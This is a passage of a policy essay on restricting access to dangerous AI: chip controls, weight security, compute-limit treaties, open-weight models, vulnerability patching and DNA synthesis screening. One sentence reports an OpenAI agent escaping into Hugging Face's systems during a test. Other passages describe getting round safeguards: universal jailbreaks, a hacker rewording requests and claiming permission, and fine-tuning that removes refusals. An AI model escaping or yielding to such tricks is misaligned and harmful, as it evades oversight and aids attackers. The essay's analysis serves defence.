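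Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to hold one another back by threatening to sabotage any AI project that would let one country dominate the rest. Terrorists and small pariah states are less predictable, so they want to limit what those actors can do rather than rely on threats. They also think wider access to AI would not help defenders in biology, or defenders of infrastructure that is seldom updated, because attackers have too great an advantage in both areas.

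### Chips, weights and safeguards

Under one plan for restricting access, governments would track AI chips, companies would guard the weights of their best models, and developers would build safeguards into the models that customers use.

Anyone selling high-end AI chips would need a licence that names the buyer, and would have to report later resales and moves. Inspectors would visit data centres, tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there, and officials would supervise the disposal of old ones. Software on a chip can also time signals from several known landmarks to locate the chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. The software could then shut the chip down if someone had smuggled it abroad.

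Tracking AI chips makes it harder to train a model or to run a large one on private servers. But it doesn't stop someone from using a model through a monthly subscription or running a small one on a gaming graphics card. A chip's location also doesn't show whether its user is researching cancer or planning to poison people.

To prevent theft of model weights, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend fairly ordinary measures, such as giving fewer employees access and vetting those who have it. They want security good enough to stop rich terrorist groups and employees who would leak a model on principle, but consider it implausible to keep out a superpower's spies. Trying to do so could take years and would drive away the many Chinese researchers at American companies. Security designed to stop terrorists might not stop North Korea, which is a small pariah state, but whose hackers the FBI blames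 for the $6.3 billion Binance theft of October 2026.

Guarding a model's weights is also useless if the developer publishes them, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

The safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering questions and answers, and "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when its internal processing involves weapons. Companies would also verify their customers' identities, so that a verified virologist could ask questions that an anonymous new user could not. Governments would test the safeguards, and the law would presume developers partly responsible if someone used their models to cause a disaster.

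| Control | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Training a model, or running a large downloaded or stolen one | Renting a model, or running a small one on a gaming card |
| Guarding weights | Stealing a model | Renting, copying from a model's answers, and downloading whatever developers publish |
| Safeguards and customer checks | Misusing a rented model, or copying from its answers | Any model whose weights the attacker has |

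Controls on dangerous AI mostly block different routes to it, so they protect less than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest when they compare them to slices of Swiss cheese that cover one another's holes. If every attacker had to pass three independent barriers that each stop 90% of attempts, only one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. An attacker who can choose a route needs to pass only one barrier, which would work at least one time in ten. Some controls do overlap. For example, someone who steals a very large model still needs servers to run it.

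### If bombs needed less uranium every year

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, objects in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that such controls become less effective over time. She says a government can monitor the most advanced models by concentrating on a few enormous data centres, but to prevent novices from making smallpox it has to restrict a fixed level of AI capability, and the cost of reaching that level keeps falling.

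Toner asks readers to imagine that advances in nuclear technology kept reducing the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb. Inspectors could start by watching large uranium stocks and advanced enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more intrusive and less effective every year. According to Toner, an AI task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Recent measurements suggest the lag can be less than a year.

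The security scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear comparison more broadly in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They point out that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, so restricting it sacrifices more benefits. AI also depends on nothing as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, because a single Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced ones, but Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually. Finally, acquiring even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the military value of AI rises gradually as models improve.

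This last difference matters more for rivalry between armies than for misuse. A small actor may need AI for only one fixed task, such as turning a published security fix into a working attack on a hospital that hasn't installed it. An old model that can do the task is then as useful as a new one.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, see more merit in comparing AI to nuclear technology. They agree that both need finite physical inputs, and that few actors have enough computing power to build an advanced model. But nuclear power stations can run without bomb-grade uranium, so inspectors can enforce a clear limit on enrichment. AI has no similar limit, because a model that helps chemists design drugs may also help someone make a nerve agent. A finished model is also software that people can copy at almost no cost.

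Klyman and Piliero would rather restrict what governments do with AI than what they possess. They cite the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property by hacking. Horowitz and Kahn similarly prefer international standards like those for civil aviation. These ideas suit governments and companies that have something to gain from following rules, but not ransomware gangs, which won't agree to them.

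None of these critics shows that delay is worthless. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls gain a limited amount of time, and Toner supports limited efforts to postpone the spread of dangerous capabilities so that society can prepare. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that it gives governments time to increase resilience. Toner therefore describes them somewhat unfairly as explicit advocates of indefinite restriction, though they never say how long they expect the restrictions to work. The main disagreement is about how much surveillance and lost benefit a few years of delay would justify.

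Righetti's estimates of the risk of a deliberate epidemic give a rough idea of how much delay would help. In Righetti's scenario, AI that helps many more people make viruses raises the annual risk from 0.15% to about 1%. Delaying this by three years would avoid about a 2.5% chance of such an epidemic, even if everyone gained access afterwards. If a typical one killed 2.5 million people, as Righetti assumes, the delay would save more than 60,000 lives on average. The true figure could be many times higher or close to zero, but the calculation shows that a control can be worthwhile even if it is certain to fail eventually.

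### A limit that wears away

Legal limits on computing power can weaken quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would ban any training run using more than 10^24 operations (basic arithmetic steps), about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need inspectors' approval. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mainly fear that an AI system far more capable than people will escape human control, but they expect a halt in AI development to reduce misuse as well.

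They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability threefold each year. If the legal limit stays at L, then after t years a permitted run can achieve what would originally have taken:

L × 3^t

If efficiency triples each year, it rises 243-fold in five years. A developer could then legally use 10^24 operations to achieve what once took about 2.4 × 10^26, which is roughly 60 times the computing used for DeepSeek-R1.

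To stop the permitted capability from rising, regulators would have to divide the limit by three every year and look for ever smaller groups of chips. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, without monitoring. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, which Scher and colleagues consider slow enough to be impractical. The last column of the table shows how many H100s could reach the lowered limit in the same two years.

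| Years from now | What a run of 10^24 is worth at today's efficiency | Limit needed to hold capability steady | H100s that could reach that limit in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 0.07 |

Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably easy to find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and say finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Even 16 chips, their starting point, would likely be hard to find. After three years, inspectors would need to find individual chips, and after five, less processing power than a good gaming card provides, worth about $2,000 at 2025 prices. By then, anyone who had kept 16 H100s could complete a forbidden training run in three days.

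At that point, regulators would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and say it would be morally undesirable even if it were. They therefore propose banning research that makes training more efficient or AI chips faster. If such a ban slowed progress to 1.2-fold a year, a run of 10^24 operations after five years would achieve only as much as one of 2.5 × 10^24 at the start, and the limit would hardly need to change.

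But a research ban has to cover people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to keep track of. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical skills. A single good idea can also bring several years' worth of progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

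The threefold rate is also uncertain. If the rate were twofold a year, a permitted run in five years would be equivalent to one 32 times larger today. At fivefold, it would be equivalent to one more than 3,000 times larger. Mertens and colleagues found that shared methods improved slowly at the frontier, while the computing needed to reach modest fixed scores fell much faster. Limits may therefore last longest for the most advanced capabilities and shortest for those that small actors could already use.

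Even a limit that never weakened would apply only to new training. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and published the weights of many of them. The draft would restrict further large-scale training of these models, but Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using them.

Restrictions that worked much better than this could turn a lag of months into one of several years. If every developer stopped publishing strong models and nobody stole or copied one, small actors would have to wait until they could afford to train their own. In the earlier example of a $400 million capability, that wait was a little over three years for a company with $5 million and more than seven for an individual with $10,000. It might be longer for those who lacked the skill or the data. To make the lag last for decades, governments would also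 have to hold back research and chip-making.

### How well the controls work today

American export controls on AI chips are aimed mainly at China, but they don't keep all advanced chips out. After the United States introduced strict limits in 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers modified chips that fell just below them, until the government tightened the rules a year later. Horowitz and Kahn mention reports of large-scale smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

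Such leaks might be tolerable if the aim is to slow a superpower that needs hundreds of thousands of chips, but they are much more serious if the aim is to keep chips from small groups. One per cent of 140,000 chips is 1,400, enough for more than 80 clusters of the size that Scher and colleagues would allow without monitoring. A small group may not need a smuggler, since it can rent chips or buy a few openly. Toner similarly says that export controls can reduce the number of players able to build a world-class cluster but can't stop someone from stacking eight processors in a basement.

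Chips that report their location and stop working for unauthorized users would help, but the technology is immature. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that versions able to withstand attacks by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. As of late 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate. They also warn that current chips probably have security flaws that would let their owners bypass remote monitoring.

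How well companies protect their model weights is harder to judge from outside, because they don't publish the details and might not know about a theft. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) described 38 ways to attack a developer, including bribing staff and tampering with equipment before delivery. Sharing weights even with a limited group is risky. Meta gave researchers access to its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum.

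A company can also lose much of a model's value without anyone stealing its weights. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes the reaction in Washington after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The US Treasury secretary floated sanctions, and officials and others argued over whether Chinese developers had distilled American models by training their own models on the American models' answers. If they had, guarding the weights would not have helped. The American companies would have needed to spot the suspicious customers among millions of ordinary ones.

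Safeguards work best on closed models, though not perfectly. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get round them before one succeeded. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. A universal jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. A closed model's developer can at least block a jailbreak after learning of it.

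Open-weight models are far less protected. The Next Web reports that another nonprofit, SaferAI, tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2. The model trailed the leading closed ones by only a few months in hacking and biology, and it attempted every offensive hacking task and every biology task with possible harmful uses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. The US government's testers had found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, so its refusals may depend heavily on how a request is worded, which an attacker can easily change.

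GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, can add filters to its own online service, but they don't apply when someone runs the weights elsewhere. The French company Mistral has released an open-weight filter called Shieldstral that can screen another model's inputs and outputs. It could help a business keep its chatbot safe, but someone running a model to cause harm can leave it off.

Better refusal training would not solve this either. It usually leaves the dangerous information in the model, and a little further training can make the model provide it. Klyman and Piliero call such changes easy and inexpensive.

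A more promising method is to prevent the model from learning dangerous information at all. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of several models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and were no worse at unrelated tasks.

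These results are encouraging, but the models were small, and they could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, so a user with a good collection of scientific papers could undo part of the protection. The method probably suits biology better than hacking, because a developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still produce a good programming assistant. It would be much harder to teach a model to fix security flaws without also teaching it to find them. Filtering protects the public only if every developer of a strong open-weight model does it, and Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

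Restricting open models would also deprive defenders of a useful tool. Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into its systems during a test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Delangue's argument is stronger for organisations like Hugging Face, which have the staff to use such a model in an emergency, but it doesn't justify publishing a model that could help novices make a biological virus.

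### Who would have to agree

No government can impose these controls alone. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. An American ban on publishing weights would achieve even less, because Chinese companies already publish most of the best open-weight models.

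Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue organised with Tsinghua University. Kyle Chan, an American contributor, proposes that the two countries agree on common safety guidelines for releasing models. Otherwise, people who mean harm can use models from whichever country restricts them less. He also wants the governments to share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, and to set up a hotline, because a quick call could prevent retaliation if someone made an attack on one country look as if it came from the other.

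The Chinese contributors broadly agree that the two countries have a common interest in preventing misuse, but they want few restrictions on the technology itself. Qi Haotian warns that broad limits could hold back poorer countries, and recommends small practical steps aimed at specific dangers. Zheng Lefeng considers cooperation between the two countries necessary but far from sufficient, since attackers can use models from anywhere. He would extend any agreement through the United Nations and focus it on the most catastrophic uses. Michael O'Hanlon, another American, is less hopeful, because governments have never agreed on a way to verify the treaty against biological weapons, and computers are as easy to hide as laboratories.

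Xiao, who works at the Tsinghua centre, thinks misuse by small actors is perhaps the most promising subject for official talks. She suggests starting with cyberattacks and biology, for example by agreeing on voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled attacks. In her view, the main obstacles are political. Each government treats the other's AI products as a security threat, and new sanctions just before a meeting could ruin it.

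Those talks have slowly begun. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, two years after the only previous round. The US wanted to cooperate in monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. In September, officials discussed AI during wider trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which carries the Chinese state news agency's account, calls the exchanges candid and constructive. Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two countries planned a continuing dialogue.

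Xi and Trump then met in Washington. According to the Chinese government's account, Xi said the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *'Always under human control'*). The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, although American officials had announced plans for a line to report AI incidents (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

An incident line could keep a small group's attack from starting a war, but it would not make the attack harder to carry out. An agreement to stop publishing the weights of dangerous models would most limit small actors' access. China has less reason to want this than the United States does, because its companies lead in open-weight models and Xi has publicly supported them. Stanford researcher Graham Webster, cited by The Next Web, also notes that Chinese AI rules focus more on political content and social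 stability than on catastrophic hacking or biological misuse. American policy has a gap too, since the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly don't yet cover open-weight ones.

### What would happen to a state that refused

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues is unusually explicit about non-members. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision, which gives most small states a good reason to join. They would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make them. They would also need permission to sell non-members other advanced chips, a category broad enough to include the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Non-members could still rent supervised chips over the internet, but Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban this too.

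If a state outside the treaty began a forbidden training run, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or if there was no time for them, any member could sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Under the draft, members would presume that anyone who breaks the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so claiming another purpose, such as better translation, would not protect a state. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and would be subject to the same measures afterwards.

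North Korea has already tested a weaker version of this arrangement. It left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building bombs despite the sanctions that followed, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. It can now answer an air strike with nuclear weapons. A small state without such weapons would be easier to intimidate, at least while a forbidden training run still needed a building large enough to find. Once the same run needs only a few chips in a single room, other governments might never learn of it, and few would risk a war over a suspicion.

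The treaty would also barely affect North Korea's present methods, because the country's hackers use models that other people have trained and the draft mainly restricts training. Scher and colleagues accept that controlling how people use existing models would require more invasive measures. North Korea could refuse to sign, never train a model, and keep stealing with models it has already downloaded.

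## Can society prepare before a capability spreads?

Delaying access to a dangerous AI capability helps more if people use the time to prepare. Toner calls this time the adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly forecast what a capability will let attackers do and ends when the capability is widely available. In 2026, the buffer for hacking was long enough for a browser maker to fix hundreds of flaws. But hospitals often take more than a year to update their equipment, and some pandemic defences take much longer.

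### Warning and lag

The buffer is the sum of two periods:

buffer = warning before the capability first appears + lag before anyone can get it

AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months for hacking covers only the lag. Toner favors lengthening both the lag and the warning period. Developers can extend the lag by keeping new frontier models private for a while. Researchers can extend the warning period with better forecasts, and Toner welcomes uplift trials because they help show how close models are to being useful for biological weapons.

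In 2025, she argued that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. OpenAI had recently reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help with this. The warning concerned Deep Research, a tool built on its o3 model. About a year later, a model that fits on one gaming graphics card came close to o3 in general ability. General ability is a poor guide to skill in biology, but if the two improved together, this buffer lasted only about a year.

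Early forecasts can also be wrong. A government that had spent heavily because of OpenAI's warning might have looked foolish later in 2025, when the Massachusetts laboratory trial showed no gain from AI at the core tasks. But any masks and disease monitoring it paid for would also have helped in a natural epidemic.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) examines what people can do if they assume a capability will spread. It sorts the responses into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. For example, all three apply to a terrorist group's use of AI to attack a city's electricity supply.

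Avoidance makes the group less likely to attempt an attack. For example, governments can agree to pursue and prosecute hackers across borders. Defence makes an attack less likely to succeed. The power company might use AI to find and patch flaws, and share information about intrusions with other companies. Remedies limit the damage once the power is off. Hospitals can switch to backup generators, engineers can follow a restart procedure they have already rehearsed, and a compensation scheme can spread the cost.

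The benefits multiply, because each type of response reduces a different part of the expected damage:

expected damage = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose that hackers make ten attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of causing a $1 billion blackout. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. Halving the number of attempts, their chance of success and the damage from each blackout cuts it to $125 million. These reductions multiply because an attack causes a blackout only if someone attempts it and it succeeds. Restrictions on access to AI rarely combine this well, because an attacker needs only one route to a model.

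Remedies require the least foresight. A backup generator works just as well whether a storm or hackers cut the power, and whether the hackers used this year's AI model or next year's. But people may not act even when they understand both the danger and the solution. Bernardi and colleagues point out that measures against smoking took decades to introduce after its effects were widely understood.

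### How long an update takes

Hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment, according to MedWrench, a website about medical equipment. More than half of the equipment has a critical flaw. Hospital security teams are short of resources, and clinical staff put off updates that might disrupt their work. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, finds that health care technology can take over a year to patch at scale, compared with days or weeks for consumer products.

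If the lag is five months and the hospital starts a 491-day update when a frontier model first has the capability, it will finish about 11 months after attackers can get it. To finish in time, it would have to start about 11 months before any frontier model had the capability. Nobody can install a fix for a flaw that hasn't been found, so an early warning is mainly useful for speeding up future updates and disconnecting old machines from the internet.

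ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* describes a programme to help hospitals, including small rural ones, secure vulnerable equipment in days instead of months. The agency also joined the defence research agency DARPA in a two-year competition to build AI systems that find and patch software flaws. Bernardi and colleagues cite the competition as a case of preparing for a capability before it spreads. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that the teams released their systems as open source. The release came in 2025, months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. However, hospitals must still install the patches these systems write.

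Power companies face similar delays. Rules for the larger parts of the North American grid give operators 35 days to assess a new security patch, then another 35 to install it or write a plan for managing the risk. Operators who install the patch on that schedule would finish well within a five-month lag, but those who write a plan can leave the flaw in place for much longer. The rules don't cover water companies or most local electricity networks.

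### What defenders did with Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave access only to about 50 organisations, many of which maintain important software. If it had released the model to everyone, attackers could have rented it that day, leaving defenders no time to prepare.

Mozilla provides the clearest evidence that defenders fixed flaws as a result. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The security company Palo Alto Networks issued a release with over five times as many patches as usual. Most of the first partners found hundreds of serious flaws within a month, but Anthropic did not publish how many they had fixed.

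Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. By 22 May, it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Before reporting most flaws, someone had to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it was and check that no fix already existed. Writing a patch then took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

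In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) objected that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders needed to check its figures. Anthropic's main explanation was that the project was still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw is made public. That explanation became less convincing over the summer. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the company's public ledger of open-source flaws nearly five months after the project began.

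| Status after nearly five months | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet in the ledger | 23,417 | 89.5% |
| In the ledger, but apparently not reported to the maintainer | 191 | 0.7% |
| Reported, but not confirmed as fixed | 2,096 | 8.0% |
| Fixed | 202 | 0.8% |
| Withdrawn or duplicate | 247 | 0.9% |

Anthropic's dashboard listed a higher number of fixes, 421, but that is still under 2% of the findings. Mozilla alone had fixed more flaws than the ledger showed for all the open-source projects combined. Some of the unfixed findings are false alarms or minor bugs. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% as serious. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about software flaws, but he took these figures from Anthropic's records.

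The delay seems to come more from a shortage of people than of AI. Anthropic reported that its Claude Security service, which used the publicly available Opus 4.7, had helped businesses patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The businesses were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and health care. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. By September, anyone could build complete exploits with GLM-5.3, so these organisations had a head start of only about three months.

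### Was the restriction pointless?

On 22 June, the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, known as the Five Eyes, jointly warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). They told organisations to patch faster, deal with software that no longer gets updates, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse their response to a break-in. The agencies admit that none of this advice is new. But limiting access can help even against flaws that nobody has found, because a hacker can't directly attack a machine that isn't connected to anything.

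Four days later, Uren (2026) argued in the Lawfare article *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that keeping dangerous models from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle". He wanted governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos on their desk. His main example was the novice who broke into 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations, and the hacker got past each flag by rewording the request and insisting he had permission. Uren thought an open-weight model could already have done the same work.

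That was good evidence about routine hacking, but not about Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of any open-weight model in June. The restriction still had a purpose then, and Mozilla's fixes show that defenders could benefit from it. Uren was right that the advantage would be short-lived. What the restriction achieved therefore depends mainly on how many flaws people fixed before September, and they fixed few in open-source software.

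### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists routinely order custom DNA sequences from companies that make them. In synthesis screening, the company compares the order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. This can stop an attacker no matter which AI model they use, if any.

For *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (2026), Edison, Shay Toner and Esvelt ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, from 38 DNA suppliers. With the knowledge of law enforcement, they used a false name and the address of an organisation with no laboratory. Thirty-six suppliers sent the fragments. Only one asked for proof that the research was authorised, and it did so because it had noticed a different order for fragments of the gene for the poison ricin.

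The orders were legal because American rules covered complete dangerous sequences but not fragments. Several companies had recognised the sequences and sent them anyway, saying they would lose customers to less careful competitors if they delayed legal orders for checks.

The fragments were a long way from a weapon, because making an infectious virus from them takes considerable skill and exposure to related strains of flu has given many people some immunity. Even so, Edison and colleagues calculate that a 10% chance of a new pandemic would mean several million deaths on average.

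The results are also a few years old. The researchers, quoted by UNMC, the University of Nebraska's medical centre, say they describe screening practices in October 2023. Some screening software has since improved. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four programs whose makers had updated them to recognise dangerous proteins redesigned by AI. Two reliably detected even short fragments, and the other two did better after further upgrades. Defenders made these improvements before any known attack of this kind.

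Getting companies to use such tools has taken much longer. US government advisers reported on the security risks of synthetic pathogens in December 2006, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Almost 20 years later, on 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy with independent testing and penalties. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. New machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory will have to refuse any job that a verified screening program hasn't approved. Researchers who break the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

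The policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a lone attacker could look for a supplier that serves only private customers. The Chinese journalist 王 (2026) reports further objections from biosecurity experts in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy leaves out DNA-making machines already in use, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the agency enforcing it will get enough money.

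Congress could close the main gap, but by mid-November it had passed neither of the two bills on the subject. Senator Cotton's office lists the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies among the supporters of the Senate bill. Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to want a law, because it would make their competitors bear the same costs. France provides some evidence that rules increase screening. After it publicised rules covering longer fragments in 2024, many more of the companies that supply French researchers began using screening tools, including free ones they had previously turned down.

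Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could also lead foreign companies to adopt screening to keep access to American customers. Chinese suppliers, which Edison and colleagues did not test, have an estimated 40% of the world market.

Even the campaigners for screening don't expect complete coverage soon. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want to keep attackers from knowing which suppliers don't screen, since attackers would otherwise order from them.

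### Vaccines, masks and monitoring

Gronvall considers screening only one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness. Toner suggests measures such as antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, factories that can quickly increase vaccine production, and stockpiles of protective equipment. She stresses that she is not a biosecurity expert and that these are only examples.

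All of these take far longer than the few months that open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Researchers have worked for decades on a universal flu vaccine, which would protect against strains that don't exist yet. Masks are much simpler, but someone has to keep paying for them. The United States distributed about 85 million N95 respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived more than ten years later.

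Disease monitoring takes time to establish because laboratories need regular samples from normal times to recognise what is unusual. One method, metagenomic sequencing, reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, so it can detect a pathogen that nobody was looking for. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, treat COVID-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in American monitoring, and call for systems that are always ready. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) similarly concludes that the American system is structurally unable to detect and respond to some types of threat.

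A government that waits for a clear forecast of AI-assisted biological attacks will probably start preparing too late. By June 2026, the heads of major AI companies had publicly warned that AI could remove the knowledge barriers to biological weapons, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. A stockpile ordered that month could still have helped within a year or two, but a new type of vaccine would probably have taken longer.

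### Who is left unprotected

Toner admits that very fast progress could defeat her strategy. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." If a hospital needs 16 months to adapt to each new hacking capability, and a new one appears every six months, the same overworked staff will soon be dealing with nearly three at once. Someone could also discover a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, and then there would be no lag at all.

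The organisations that get early access tend to be large, well connected and able to meet strict security requirements. By June, Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations, but it thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools. ChinaFile reports that even the European Union's cybersecurity agency had to wait until around the end of May for an invitation, and that Chinese officials asked for access but didn't get it. Many other people benefit when a large software company fixes its products, but small clinics and local water companies often have nobody with the time to install the updates.

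In a pandemic, poor countries are likely to wait longest for protection. A year after Britain began vaccinating the public against COVID-19, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

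## How far could access widen over the coming decades?

New vaccines and monitoring systems can take a decade or more to build, so governments need some idea of what small actors will be able to do by then. If recent trends continue, a home computer will be able to run models as capable as today's best within a few years. These trends come mainly from cheaper chips, better algorithms and copying from stronger models, and each of these could stop for its own reasons.

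### Where cheaper chips might stop

The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.4-fold a year, doubling roughly every two years. Part of the past improvement won't repeat. Pilz and colleagues note that chips designed for less precise numbers gained up to tenfold in performance per dollar. Developers have gone from 32 bits per number to 16, then 8 and sometimes 4, which leaves little room for further cuts.

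Energy sets a firmer limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how efficient today's type of chip could ever become. Such a chip uses energy mainly to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance × voltage²)

Erasing a bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat, and a transistor needs at least ten times that much energy to work reliably. Engineers can shorten the wires and lower the voltage, but there are limits to both. Ho and colleagues set a plausible range for each quantity and repeatedly drew random values from those ranges. Their central estimate of the limit is about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. The uncertainty is about fivefold either way, so the limit could easily be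 40 or 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

The energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. If that pace continued from 2023, chips would reach the lower figure in about 2037, the central estimate in about 2044, and the higher figure in about 2050.

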